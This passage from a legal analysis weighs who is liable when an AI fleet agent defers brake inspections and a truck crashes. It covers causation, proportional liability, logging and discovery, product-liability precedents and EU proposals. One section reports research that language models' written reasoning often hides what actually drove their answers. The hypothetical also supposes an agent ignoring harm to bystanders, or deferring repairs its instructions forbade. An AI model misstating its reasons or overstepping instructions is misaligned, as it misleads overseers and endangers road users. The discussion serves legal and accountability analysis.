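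The NTSB especially criticized the airline and the FAA for apparently treating the jackscrew's lack of significant maintenance history as a sufficient reason to check it less often. An agent that learned from a carrier's records could easily do the same with brakes, because brakes rarely fail and most records of past deferrals would show no harm. The board recommended that airlines supply technical data for each task before changing its interval, and that intervals allow for missed or badly done tasks.

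Alaska admitted liability for the crash in June 2003, and Boeing, which had merged with the aircraft's manufacturer, decided not to contest liability, according to The Seattle Times' *Alaska admits liability in Flight 261 crash* (2003). No court therefore had to rule on what caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *No Charges to Be Filed Over the Crash of Alaska Flight 261* reported that the companies had settled all but one of the 88 wrongful-death suits, for between a few million dollars and about $20 million each. An international treaty protected the airline from punitive damages, and a judge exempted Boeing from them. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation without filing charges, for lack of evidence.

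### Paying in proportion to the added risk

A court could also abandon the all-or-nothing rule. Under proportional liability, the carrier would pay each of the six victims one third of their $5 million loss, or about $1.67 million. The total, $10 million, would equal the harm its policy added. In *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a fixed threshold makes defendants pay too little when the probability of causation tends to fall below it and too much when it tends to fall above it, while proportional liability makes them pay an amount that matches the harm they cause.

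Proportional liability gives the two victims whom the carrier's carelessness injured a third of what they lost, while the ordinary rule would give them nothing. The usual complaint is that it gets every individual case wrong, because those two receive too little and the other four receive money for crashes that the carelessness did not cause. This is a serious drawback, especially for somebody with large medical bills, and a good reason to prefer physical evidence where it exists.

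American courts have accepted proportional liability in only a few areas. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed each manufacturer to be held liable in proportion to its share of the market. The motorist, by contrast, knows whose truck it was but not whether deferring the repair caused the crash.

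Medical cases about a lost chance of survival are a much closer match for a crash after a deferred repair. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a patient whose chance of survival was already below one half. The highest court in Massachusetts let the family recover damages in proportion to the chance he had lost. But it limited the decision to medical malpractice, where a patient has gone to a doctor to protect that chance. The Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise such claims in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). A motorist who asked for a third of the damages after a truck crash would probably be asking a court to make new law.

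### A duty to keep the truck safe

The probability of one third depends on how the motorist describes what the carrier did wrong. If the wrong was postponing an inspection, the truck should be compared with trucks inspected on time, which would still have had four of the six crashes. That leaves a one-in-three chance that the delay caused the crash, which is too low to prove causation. If the wrong was running a truck with unsafe brakes, the comparison is with a truck whose brakes work. That truck would not have had a brake-failure crash, so the same evidence proves causation in all six cases.

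Federal law gives the motorist some basis for the broader description. Section 396.3 of the truck maintenance rules (eCFR, *Part 396*) requires carriers to inspect, repair and maintain their vehicles systematically. It also requires parts to be in "safe and proper operating condition at all times." Section 396.7 forbids operating a vehicle in a condition likely to cause an accident or a breakdown. Neither provision mentions reasonable care.

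The rules are much less strict about dates. Guidance in the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Section § 396.3* (2020) explains that the section sets no intervals for inspection or repair because suitable intervals depend on the fleet. Section 396.17 requires a full inspection at least every 12 months, but a carrier could meet that deadline and still postpone many shorter checks. The agent's deferrals therefore do not automatically break a federal rule.

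Ignoring a driver's complaint is different because the carrier has a clear duty to respond to it. Section 396.11 requires drivers to report defects, including brake defects, at the end of each day. Before the truck runs again, the carrier must repair any listed defect likely to affect safety and certify either that it has done so or that no repair is necessary. An agent that put off such a repair until next week because the workshop was busy would place the carrier in breach of that duty, and the $40 saving would not excuse the delay.

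Under the doctrine of negligence per se, some courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety law as negligence in itself. The law must aim to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the claimant. Brake rules plainly do both for other road users, so the motorist does not have to argue about what a sensible carrier would have done. The motorist must still prove that the breach caused the crash, so the doctrine is more useful if the carrier broke its duty to keep the brakes safe than if it missed an annual inspection. With a missed inspection, the motorist would also have to show what a mechanic would have found.

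Courts may be reluctant to apply negligence per se to such a broad duty. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court listed several reasons for refusing to apply the doctrine, including that a law does not clearly define the conduct it requires. "Safe and proper" leaves much of that conduct undefined. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also excuses a defendant that took reasonable care to comply. Similarly, the California case *Maloney v. Rath* did not impose strict liability for bad brakes.

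These excuses make a large difference to the carrier's incentives:

| Rule | Carrier pays if it inspects on time | Carrier pays if it defers | Carrier's position after deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, statistics only | Nothing | Nothing | Gains $8 million |
| Proportional liability | Nothing | $10 million | Loses $2 million |
| Duty to keep brakes safe, no excuses | $20 million | $30 million | Loses $2 million |
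| Same duty, but careful carriers are excused | Nothing | $30 million | Loses $22 million |

If the carrier must pay for every brake failure, whatever the reason, deferring inspections adds $10 million to its liability and saves only $8 million. It would stop deferring them, and no court would have to decide which crashes the deferrals caused. If carriers are liable only when they are careless, one that defers carelessly could go from paying nothing to paying for all six crashes. That is a much stronger deterrent, and perhaps too strong, because a carrier might avoid even sensible deferrals for fear that a jury would later call them careless.

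### When the accident suggests carelessness

Motorists without maintenance records may be able to rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The doctrine goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by in Liverpool. Barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the passer-by did not have to show exactly what had gone wrong. American courts traditionally also require that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury. In most states the doctrine allows, but does not require, a jury to infer negligence.

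The carrier would reply that four of the six crashes happen even when it inspects on time, so a brake failure is not usually a sign of carelessness. But even when an inspection is on time, someone at the carrier can carelessly inspect or repair the brakes, or ignore a warning light. If such mistakes cause enough of those four crashes, the motorist can say that most brake failures result from somebody's carelessness at the carrier, without proving whose. The doctrine therefore helps the motorist, who need not tie the crash to the agent.

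An inference of negligence from the accident alone is less useful against the integrator or the developer, because neither controls the truck. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an operation on his appendix with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court called on all the doctors and nurses involved to explain it. Courts have rarely extended that approach to companies that worked separately on a product. Once the carrier has handed over detailed records, both sides will argue mainly about those, and the inference will carry less weight.

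### The alarm settings at East Palestine

A railway accident shows how much good records can help. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Chemicals spilled and burned, and officials later released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion.

The NTSB, which completed its investigation in 2024, could track the bearing's temperature along the route. Trackside detectors measured how much hotter it was than the surrounding air. The reading was 38°F at Sebring, 103°F at Salem and 253°F at East Palestine, about 20 miles after Salem. Norfolk Southern instructed crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F, and to remove the car from the train above 200°F. The Salem reading therefore produced only a low-priority alert to railroad staff, and the crew got no alarm until it was too late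 to stop safely. The NTSB found that the low-priority alert did not reflect the bearing's true condition.

According to Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment*, the Federal Railroad Administration carried out its own investigation and agreed that an overheated bearing had caused the derailment. The agency also pointed to the railroad's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing on the detectors' readings.

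An alarm threshold is a routine decision that a company makes once and a machine then applies to every passing train. The readings survived, so anybody can work out what a different threshold would have done. A setting of 100°F would have warned the crew at Salem, which is fairly strong evidence of causation for this particular train. It doesn't settle whether the higher setting was careless, because a lower one would also have stopped many trains with sound bearings. The Hand formula would weigh those delays against the accidents a lower setting would have prevented.

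Norfolk Southern paid most of the costs of the crash. Funk (2025), in *Norfolk Southern alone should pay for $600 million settlement*, reports that the railroad agreed to pay residents $600 million and had spent more than $1 billion on the cleanup. The railroad tried to recover part of the settlement from GATX, which owned the car with the failed bearing, arguing that GATX should have taken better care of the car after it stood in floodwater during Hurricane Harvey. GATX replied that the railroad had operated and inspected the train, and in April 2025 a jury decided that GATX owed nothing. OxyVinyls, which made the vinyl chloride, settled for an undisclosed amount, and neither outcome affected what residents received.

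The federal government's settlement with the railroad, announced subject to court approval in EPA's *United States Reaches Over $310 Million Settlement with Norfolk Southern* (2024), mostly covered cleanup, safety improvements and health monitoring. Fox Business' *Norfolk Southern agrees to pay $15M civil penalty* puts the part meant as punishment at $15 million, a fortieth of the settlement with residents.

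### What the agent's log has to record

To repeat that exercise with a brake deferral, an expert would need to know what information the agent had when it deferred the repair. Federal rules require carriers to keep only some of this information. Under section 396.3, a carrier's records must show the nature and due date of each inspection, and what work mechanics did and when. The carrier has to keep these records for a year, and for six months after the truck leaves its control. It has to keep drivers' defect reports for only three months. FMCSA accepts computer records if the carrier can reproduce them on demand. None of these rules requires the carrier to record why a due date changed.

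A log that could settle the motorist's case would have to include several other things:

- The inputs as they stood at the time, such as mileage, load, route, the last brake measurement, drivers' complaints and the workshop's queue.
- The options the software rejected, including inspecting on time, with its estimate of the cost and risk of each.
- The objective, and in particular whether it gave any weight to harm to other road users.
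- The exact versions of the model, its instructions and the fleet software, and what the agent had permission to do.

With these, an expert could restore the agent, change one thing and run the decision again. If the agent inspects on time when its objective includes the cost of a crash, the objective explains the deferral. If it inspects on time when the workshop has a free slot, the carrier's shortage of mechanics was at least part of the cause. A language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so the expert would have to repeat each test many times and report how often the result changed. The test is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model and kept no copy.

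This would explain the agent's choice, but not the crash. The motorist still needs the brake measurements to show that an on-time inspection would have found the fault.

Yao would require whoever controls the logging to keep records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions that cannot be altered without leaving a trace. If records were missing or selective, a court could infer that the missing ones would have hurt the party that controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim. Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI system's goals as evidence about intent and its predictions as evidence about foresight. If the fleet agent had estimated that a deferral added a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash, the carrier could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

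That prospect gives carriers a reason to record less. Menzies, writing for the trade press in *Nuclear Ambitions*, warns fleets that every recorded maintenance delay may become evidence, and that lawyers now use AI to search such material quickly. Weston Dickson of Samsara, which sells fleet cameras and tracking systems, told an industry panel that fleets without such systems may look careless, while fleets that collect the data but ignore it "knew the risk and didn't act." A carrier can avoid the second problem by reading and acting on its own data, which would also make its trucks safer.

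### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many agents also write out reasons for their actions. A log entry might read "deferred because brake wear is low," and a jury could easily take that as the actual cause of the deferral. Research on language models gives good reason to be cautious about that inference.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer that the hint had produced.

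In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced the internal steps a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses to add two numbers. The model estimated the sum and worked out its last digit along separate paths. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one.

These are early 2025 models, and later ones may describe their choices more accurately, but a court would need evidence about the version that scheduled repairs for the motorist's truck. The brake agent's stated reason, that the wear was low, could be true and still have played no part in the decision. An expert can use that reason as a lead by changing the wear figure and checking whether the agent still defers the repair.

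### What a US court can make the companies hand over

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, is unusually broad in the United States. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the motorist can demand any relevant material that is not legally privileged, if the burden is proportionate to the case. Rule 34 lets the motorist copy and test electronic data, which could support a request to rerun the agent. Rule 30(b)(6) requires a company to choose someone to testify for it on subjects such as how it set the agent's objective. Rule 45 allows subpoenas to companies that are not defendants, so the integrator and the developer may also have to produce records. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

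Companies often object that such material is secret or that there is too much of it. A judge can deal with secrecy by limiting who sees the evidence, and volume alone does not defeat a request. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A request for records of the carrier's 200,000 deferrals a year is small by comparison, and the motorist needs all of them because one truck's log entry would not reveal the policy.

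A bigger problem is that routine deletion could remove the records of earlier deferrals that an expert would compare. A carrier must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which after a serious crash means almost immediately, but it may have no such duty while the agent is making its decisions. The motorist's lawyer will therefore want to write to the carrier, the integrator and the developer within days, asking them to keep the logs and the version of the model in use.

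Federal courts are also more lenient about lost data than Yao would like. Under Rule 37(e), a judge may tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If the company was merely careless, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm to the other side's case. The rule covers only records that once existed, so a carrier faces no penalty under it if its agent never logged the options it rejected. US courts also generally do not presume causation on the ground that a technology is complex, whereas the EU's new product liability rules sometimes allow this.

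## When can the maker of the agent be sued for a defective product?

The motorist may also have claims against the companies that made the agent. The integrator sold the carrier software that could postpone 200,000 brake inspections a year without accounting for the harm a crash could cause, and the developer trained the model inside it. The motorist bought nothing from either company, but product liability does not require a purchase. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft apparently came loose and the car veered into oncoming traffic. The California Supreme Court let the people the car hit sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders need protection even more than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker.

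### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American courts generally sort defects in the same way as the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care.
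- A design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, although each item came out as the maker intended.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Manufacturing defect claims are the easiest for an injured person to win, but software seldom has such defects because every copy is the same. One case involved Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

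Their lawyers argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) rejected this because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from what Tesla had meant to build. A manufacturing defect claim over the fleet agent would fail for the same reason, since its deferrals are what the design produces, unless the integrator had, for example, installed a corrupted update for this one carrier.

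That leaves design and warnings. Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that not using it made the product not reasonably safe.

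States differ on which test they allow. Florida accepts either, while a Texas statute requires proof of a safer alternative design in most design-defect cases. This mattered to the Benavides family because their expert, Mary Cummings, could not specify how Tesla should have designed its emergency braking. Judge Beth Bloom allowed the testimony because Cummings could say that the car had not performed as a reasonable consumer would expect. In Texas, the family would have needed more detail about an alternative design.

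### How "strict" liability moved towards negligence

When American courts adopted strict product liability in the 1960s, they were mostly thinking of manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. A jury can compare the cracked bottle with a sound one, so it need not ask how careful the factory was. When the design itself is bad, every unit has the same flaw, and there is no sound one to compare. Courts therefore began asking whether the maker could have designed the product better at an acceptable cost. That is close to the negligence test, which asks whether the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss (P × L). According to Dickinson, strict liability has drifted towards negligence for both design and warning claims.

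Some differences still help the motorist. The jury judges the software instead of the integrator's conduct, so the motorist doesn't have to identify a careless engineer or a meeting at which someone ignored a risk. An integrator that tested its agent carefully could still lose. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person who uses the risk-utility test only has to prove that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would help the motorist a great deal when the maker has nearly all the evidence.

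Courts also sometimes accept a malfunction as evidence of a defect when nobody can find the fault. Dickinson's example is the litigation over Toyotas that accelerated on their own, in which a federal judge let claims proceed in 2013 although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug. This reasoning would help the motorist less. A car accelerating by itself suggests a defect because no driver wants that, but postponing inspections is one of the things the carrier bought the agent to do, so a postponed inspection does not by itself suggest a defect.

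### Is software a product?

A defective-product claim assumes that the agent is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. It also includes things such as electricity when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, and it excludes services. Software is not tangible, and many customers now rent it by the month and run it on the supplier's computers.

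The closest early precedents concern routing information. Jeppesen publishes charts that show pilots how to approach an airport using instruments. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. Every word and figure on the Jeppesen chart for that approach was correct, but its two drawings, one from above and one from the side, seemed to share a scale. In fact, one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated the chart as a product and upheld the finding that it was defective.

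Other courts followed. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed that a West Virginia airport had a full instrument landing system. The court held that a company that mass-produces charts should bear the cost of accidents caused by defects in them. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court went further and held Jeppesen liable for a chart of an approach procedure in Alaska, even though the chart was accurate and it was the federal government that had designed the procedure badly.

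In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the appeals court that had decided *Aetna* held that strict product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court ruled for the publisher because ideas are not a product and strict liability might discourage people from publishing them. It likened an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

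The fleet agent resembles the chart much more than the encyclopedia. People don't read a deferral for its ideas, and it keeps the truck on the road even if nobody reads it. A chatbot that gave a mechanic bad advice about brake wear would be a harder case. The integrator's better argument is that it provides a service, especially if its staff customised the agent for this carrier. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects courts to assess each tool feature by feature rather than adopt a single answer. It cites a March 2026 suit against OpenAI in which an insurer treats ChatGPT as a provider of professional services, alleging that it practised law without a licence.

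Courts have moved towards treating software as a product in recent cases about harm to young people, though less far than some commentary suggests. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expression within it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

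On 25 March 2026 a California jury found for K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who blamed social media for her addiction and depression. She objected to features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations tuned to keep her watching. Her case went to the jury as a negligence claim, and the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products for the purposes of strict liability. Epstein Becker Green nonetheless reads the verdict as applying product liability logic to the design of algorithms. The verdict is good evidence that jurors will blame a company for how its software works, but it does little to establish that software is a product.

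### One extra crash in 100,000 deferrals

An error rate as low as one extra crash in 100,000 deferrals doesn't show that a design is sound, because that depends on what another design would have achieved and with what drawbacks. Here, a design that never postponed an inspection would have prevented the extra crash. The integrator could still argue that no software is perfect and that its error rate is respectable. This argument has some legal support, since Florida courts, for example, do not require a product that is incapable of hurting anyone.

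The reason the agent defers also matters. The agent in the example makes the choices its objective rewards, and it would make them again with the same information. A jury could more easily see a design fault in that than in an occasional misread date, which the integrator could fairly describe as the residual error of a sound design.

The consumer-expectation test suits this claim poorly because the ordinary user of fleet software is a trucking company, and most jurors don't know how safe such software should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The integrator's advertising might still help the motorist. Bloom cited Tesla's public claims that Autopilot was safer than human drivers as a reason ordinary consumers might trust it to avoid a collision. An integrator that promised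 "safety-first scheduling" would have created a similar expectation.

The risk-utility test is a better fit, and the motorist's case is stronger if the added risk varies between trucks. Suppose a quarter of the deferrals, 50,000 a year, involve heavily loaded trucks on mountain routes, and that these cause 1.6 of the two extra crashes on average. The fleet's totals stay the same:

| Design | Yearly saving | Extra crashes | Extra harm | Saving minus harm |
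|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as sold | $8 million | 2 | $10 million | −$2 million |
| No deferrals | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| No deferrals for loaded mountain trucks | $6 million | 0.4 | $2 million | $4 million |

Compared with the agent as sold, a ban on deferrals is better by only $2 million a year, while the selective design is better by $6 million. The selective design also prevents four fifths of the extra crashes and keeps three quarters of the saving. The integrator would struggle to call such a design unreasonable if its software already had each truck's load and route.

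The same division of the risk could help the motorist prove causation. A product claim still requires proof that the defect caused this crash, and the fleet's average figures put that probability at only one third. But if the baseline risk is the same for every truck, a deferral raises a loaded mountain truck's risk from 2 to 5.2 in 100,000, so the probability that the deferral caused such a truck's crash is 3.2 / 5.2, or about 62 percent. For the other trucks it is about 12 percent.

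### Choosing an alternative design

The motorist could propose a hard limit, a different objective or a better-trained model.

A hard limit, such as no deferrals for loaded trucks in the mountains, is the easiest to explain to a jury and to test. The Benavides family similarly argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and pointed out that Cadillac's competing system already had such a restriction. A rival fleet program with a comparable limit would help the motorist's case, but a design can be reasonable even if nobody sells it yet.

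An objective that included the expected harm from crashes would account for dangers that no fixed rule covers, but it needs a risk estimate for each truck. The integrator would say that it had no reliable estimates when it sold the software. The motorist could reply that even a rough estimate is better than treating the harm to other road users as zero.

A better-trained model is the hardest alternative to prove. The motorist would have to show that another model, given the same instructions and data, would have left in place the inspections that were dangerous to change. An expert could test this by running the carrier's old records through other models that were on the market at the time. A model released later would be weaker evidence because, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) stresses, Florida law judges a design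 by the state of the art when the company made the product. That rule is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks, because the parties would first have to agree on which version they were judging. The Federal Rules of Evidence also bar the motorist from using a fix made after the crash to prove a defect, though the fix may be admissible to show feasibility if the integrator disputes it.

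The Chamber, which filed its brief to support Tesla's appeal, also argues that safety features have drawbacks. Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, for example, might make cars brake for things that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. This is a fair point about any alternative design. A ban on brake deferrals could crowd the workshop and delay more urgent repairs to steering or tyres, and the motorist's expert would have to count any crashes this caused.

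### Whether a warning would have helped

The integrator might also be liable for failing to warn the carrier that the agent gave no weight to harm to others. Florida courts let bystanders sue over an inadequate warning to someone else. In *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), the court let a woman sue a paint maker for failing to warn painters about the fumes from paint they had mixed at her workplace.

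A maker need not warn of obvious dangers, and the agent's maker could argue that everybody knows late brake inspections are dangerous. Tesla made the same argument about driving without watching the road. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was not so obvious. Similarly, the carrier knew that brakes wear out, but it may not have known that its agent did not account for the consequences of inspecting them late.

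Where the warning appears matters too. Tesla's owner's manual had pages of warnings about Autopilot, and McGee had read none of them. Failing to read the warnings would normally defeat a claim that they were inadequate, but the manual was electronic and, according to Cummings, hard to find, so Bloom left the claim to the jury. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention but didn't mention that they might be killed if they didn't, and Bloom considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings.

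The motorist's main difficulty is showing that a warning would have changed what the carrier did. The carrier was saving $8 million a year while strangers bore the harm, so it might have ignored a warning. A design that blocked the riskiest deferrals would have worked even if the carrier didn't care about the risk.

### The developer as a supplier of parts

The developer's natural defence is that it supplied a sound component and somebody else built a bad product with it. Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. In the 1990s, for example, federal appeals courts rejected claims against DuPont over jaw implants that another company had made with DuPont's Teflon. Teflon was safe for many other uses,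 and DuPont had not helped design the implants.

A general-purpose language model is like Teflon in this respect, since thousands of companies build different things with it. If the carrier or the integrator told the model only to cut costs and keep trucks moving, and the model did so, the fault seems to lie in the objective. But if the instructions prohibited deferring maintenance after a driver complained about the brakes, and the model sometimes deferred it anyway, the flaw would be in the component, whatever product contained it.

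In the hardest case, which lies between these, the instructions don't mention drivers' complaints, but the model can read the complaints and still postpones the inspection. A sensible human planner would have objected. Courts haven't decided whether a model is defective if it fails to detect an obvious danger that its instructions left out. The motorist's best evidence would again be a competing model that did detect it.

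A developer that helps build the product loses much of its protection. In *Garcia*, the judge also let a claim against Google as a component supplier go ahead, because the plaintiff alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app. If the developer's engineers had helped the integrator tune the fleet agent, the motorist could make the same allegation. The integrator can't escape liability by blaming the model, since Jeppesen was liable in *Brocklesby* for a danger it had inherited from the government's procedure.

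### When the carrier's settings protect the integrator

The integrator might argue that the carrier created the danger by the way it set up the software. A maker is usually not liable if somebody substantially altered the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up production, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, which had sold the machine with a working gate.

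This defence would protect the integrator if it had built in a limit on risky deferrals and the carrier had paid a programmer to remove it. It would be much weaker if the carrier had only picked "minimise cost" from a menu, because the integrator wrote the menu and could easily foresee that choice. Even if the carrier had removed the limit, the integrator might still be liable for failing to warn. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the same New York court held that the maker might still have had a duty to warn about using the grinder without one.

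### Splitting fault between a maker and its user

A jury can divide responsibility when a product's design and its user's carelessness both contribute to a crash, as in *Benavides*. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee admitted looking for the phone and running the stop sign, and the experts agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided it. Bloom still let the case go to trial because an injury can have several proximate causes, and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

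In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Marquette notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver 67 percent at fault would have recovered nothing. The motorist, like Benavides and Angulo, is a bystander, so somebody else's carelessness would not reduce the motorist's compensation.

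Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

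If a jury divided the motorist's $5 million loss in the same proportions, the carrier would owe $3.35 million and the integrator $1.65 million. A jury might give the integrator a larger share, because the maintenance manager, unlike McGee, could not have prevented the crash by paying attention. But it might instead blame the carrier more than McGee was blamed, because the carrier had months to check its brake records.

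The evidence about complacency might apply more directly. Cummings criticised Tesla for judging drivers' attention by the pressure of their hands on the wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel but was not watching the road. An approval button has the same weakness, since it records that the manager clicked but not whether they read anything. If the integrator designed a screen that let one person approve 800 deferrals at once, it should have expected that person to stop reading them.

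### Scholars for and against the product route

Strict liability would spare the motorist most of these arguments about alternative designs. Dickinson considers it a workable option for AI that physically injures users or bystanders, but does not commit to it, and notes that private insurance could also cover people whom nobody has wronged. Dickinson cites two scholars who go further. David Vladeck would apply strict liability to fully autonomous machines when nobody can be shown to be at fault, and Matthew Wansley would apply it to every crash of an automated vehicle.

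The policy writer Dean Ball opposes extending product liability in this way. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball credits much of the software industry's growth to a "liability wall", which has let companies sell programs as is and disclaim responsibility by contract. Ball fears that judges will remove this protection for AI, and suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and business customers, in return for protection from tort claims. That might work well between the integrator and the carrier, but the motorist would have no part in the negotiation and would have to rely on two companies with little reason to provide generously for strangers.

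The American Law Institute's Council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan lead the project, and its participants include Judge Kuhl from K.G.M.'s case and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute chose to write principles instead of a restatement because there were too few court decisions to restate. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would include the brake crash.

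Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (May 2026) described the project as still in development, with preliminary drafts already influencing legal debate. The project's open questions include whether AI is a product or a service and how to divide liability among developers, integrators and deployers.

Articles published by the ALI Adviser alongside the project disagree about using product liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* opposes making companies pay for all the harm their AI causes, because compensating victims through companies' liability insurance would cost much more than supporters assume. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticises the 1998 Restatement for defining every malfunction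 as a departure from the product's design. Under that definition, an agent that worked as designed could not have malfunctioned, however dangerous its decisions were. A return to the older consumer-expectation test might help people injured by software that plainly misbehaves, but the motorist would still have to persuade a jury that 200,000 ordinary-looking deferrals were a malfunction.

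## What did the European Union decide, and what gap is left?

American courts are still working out whether software is a product. The European Union has passed legislation that defines it as one, so if the crash happened in Europe, the motorist would have a clearer claim against the integrator and the developer. The EU also debated two ways to make it easier to sue companies that use AI, such as the carrier, but adopted neither, so claims against those companies still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

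### Parliament's call for strict liability

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), had a draft law attached. CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains that these operators would have had to pay for harm to life, health and property. An operator was anyone who had some control over a system's risks and benefited from running it. The carrier would qualify because it sets the agent's objective and keeps the $8 million.

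Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems could not have escaped liability by proving they had been careful or by blaming the system's autonomy. California banned the autonomy defence five years later. In return, compensation for death or injury would have been capped at €2 million. These operators would also have had to buy insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, but they would have had to prove they were not.

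The fleet agent might not have been listed as a high-risk system. Parliament wanted the list to reflect how severe and how likely the harm was, and deferring a single inspection is almost harmless. The reversed burden of proof would still have helped the motorist, because a carrier that had never compared late inspections with punctual ones would have had little defence.

### The Commission's milder proposal

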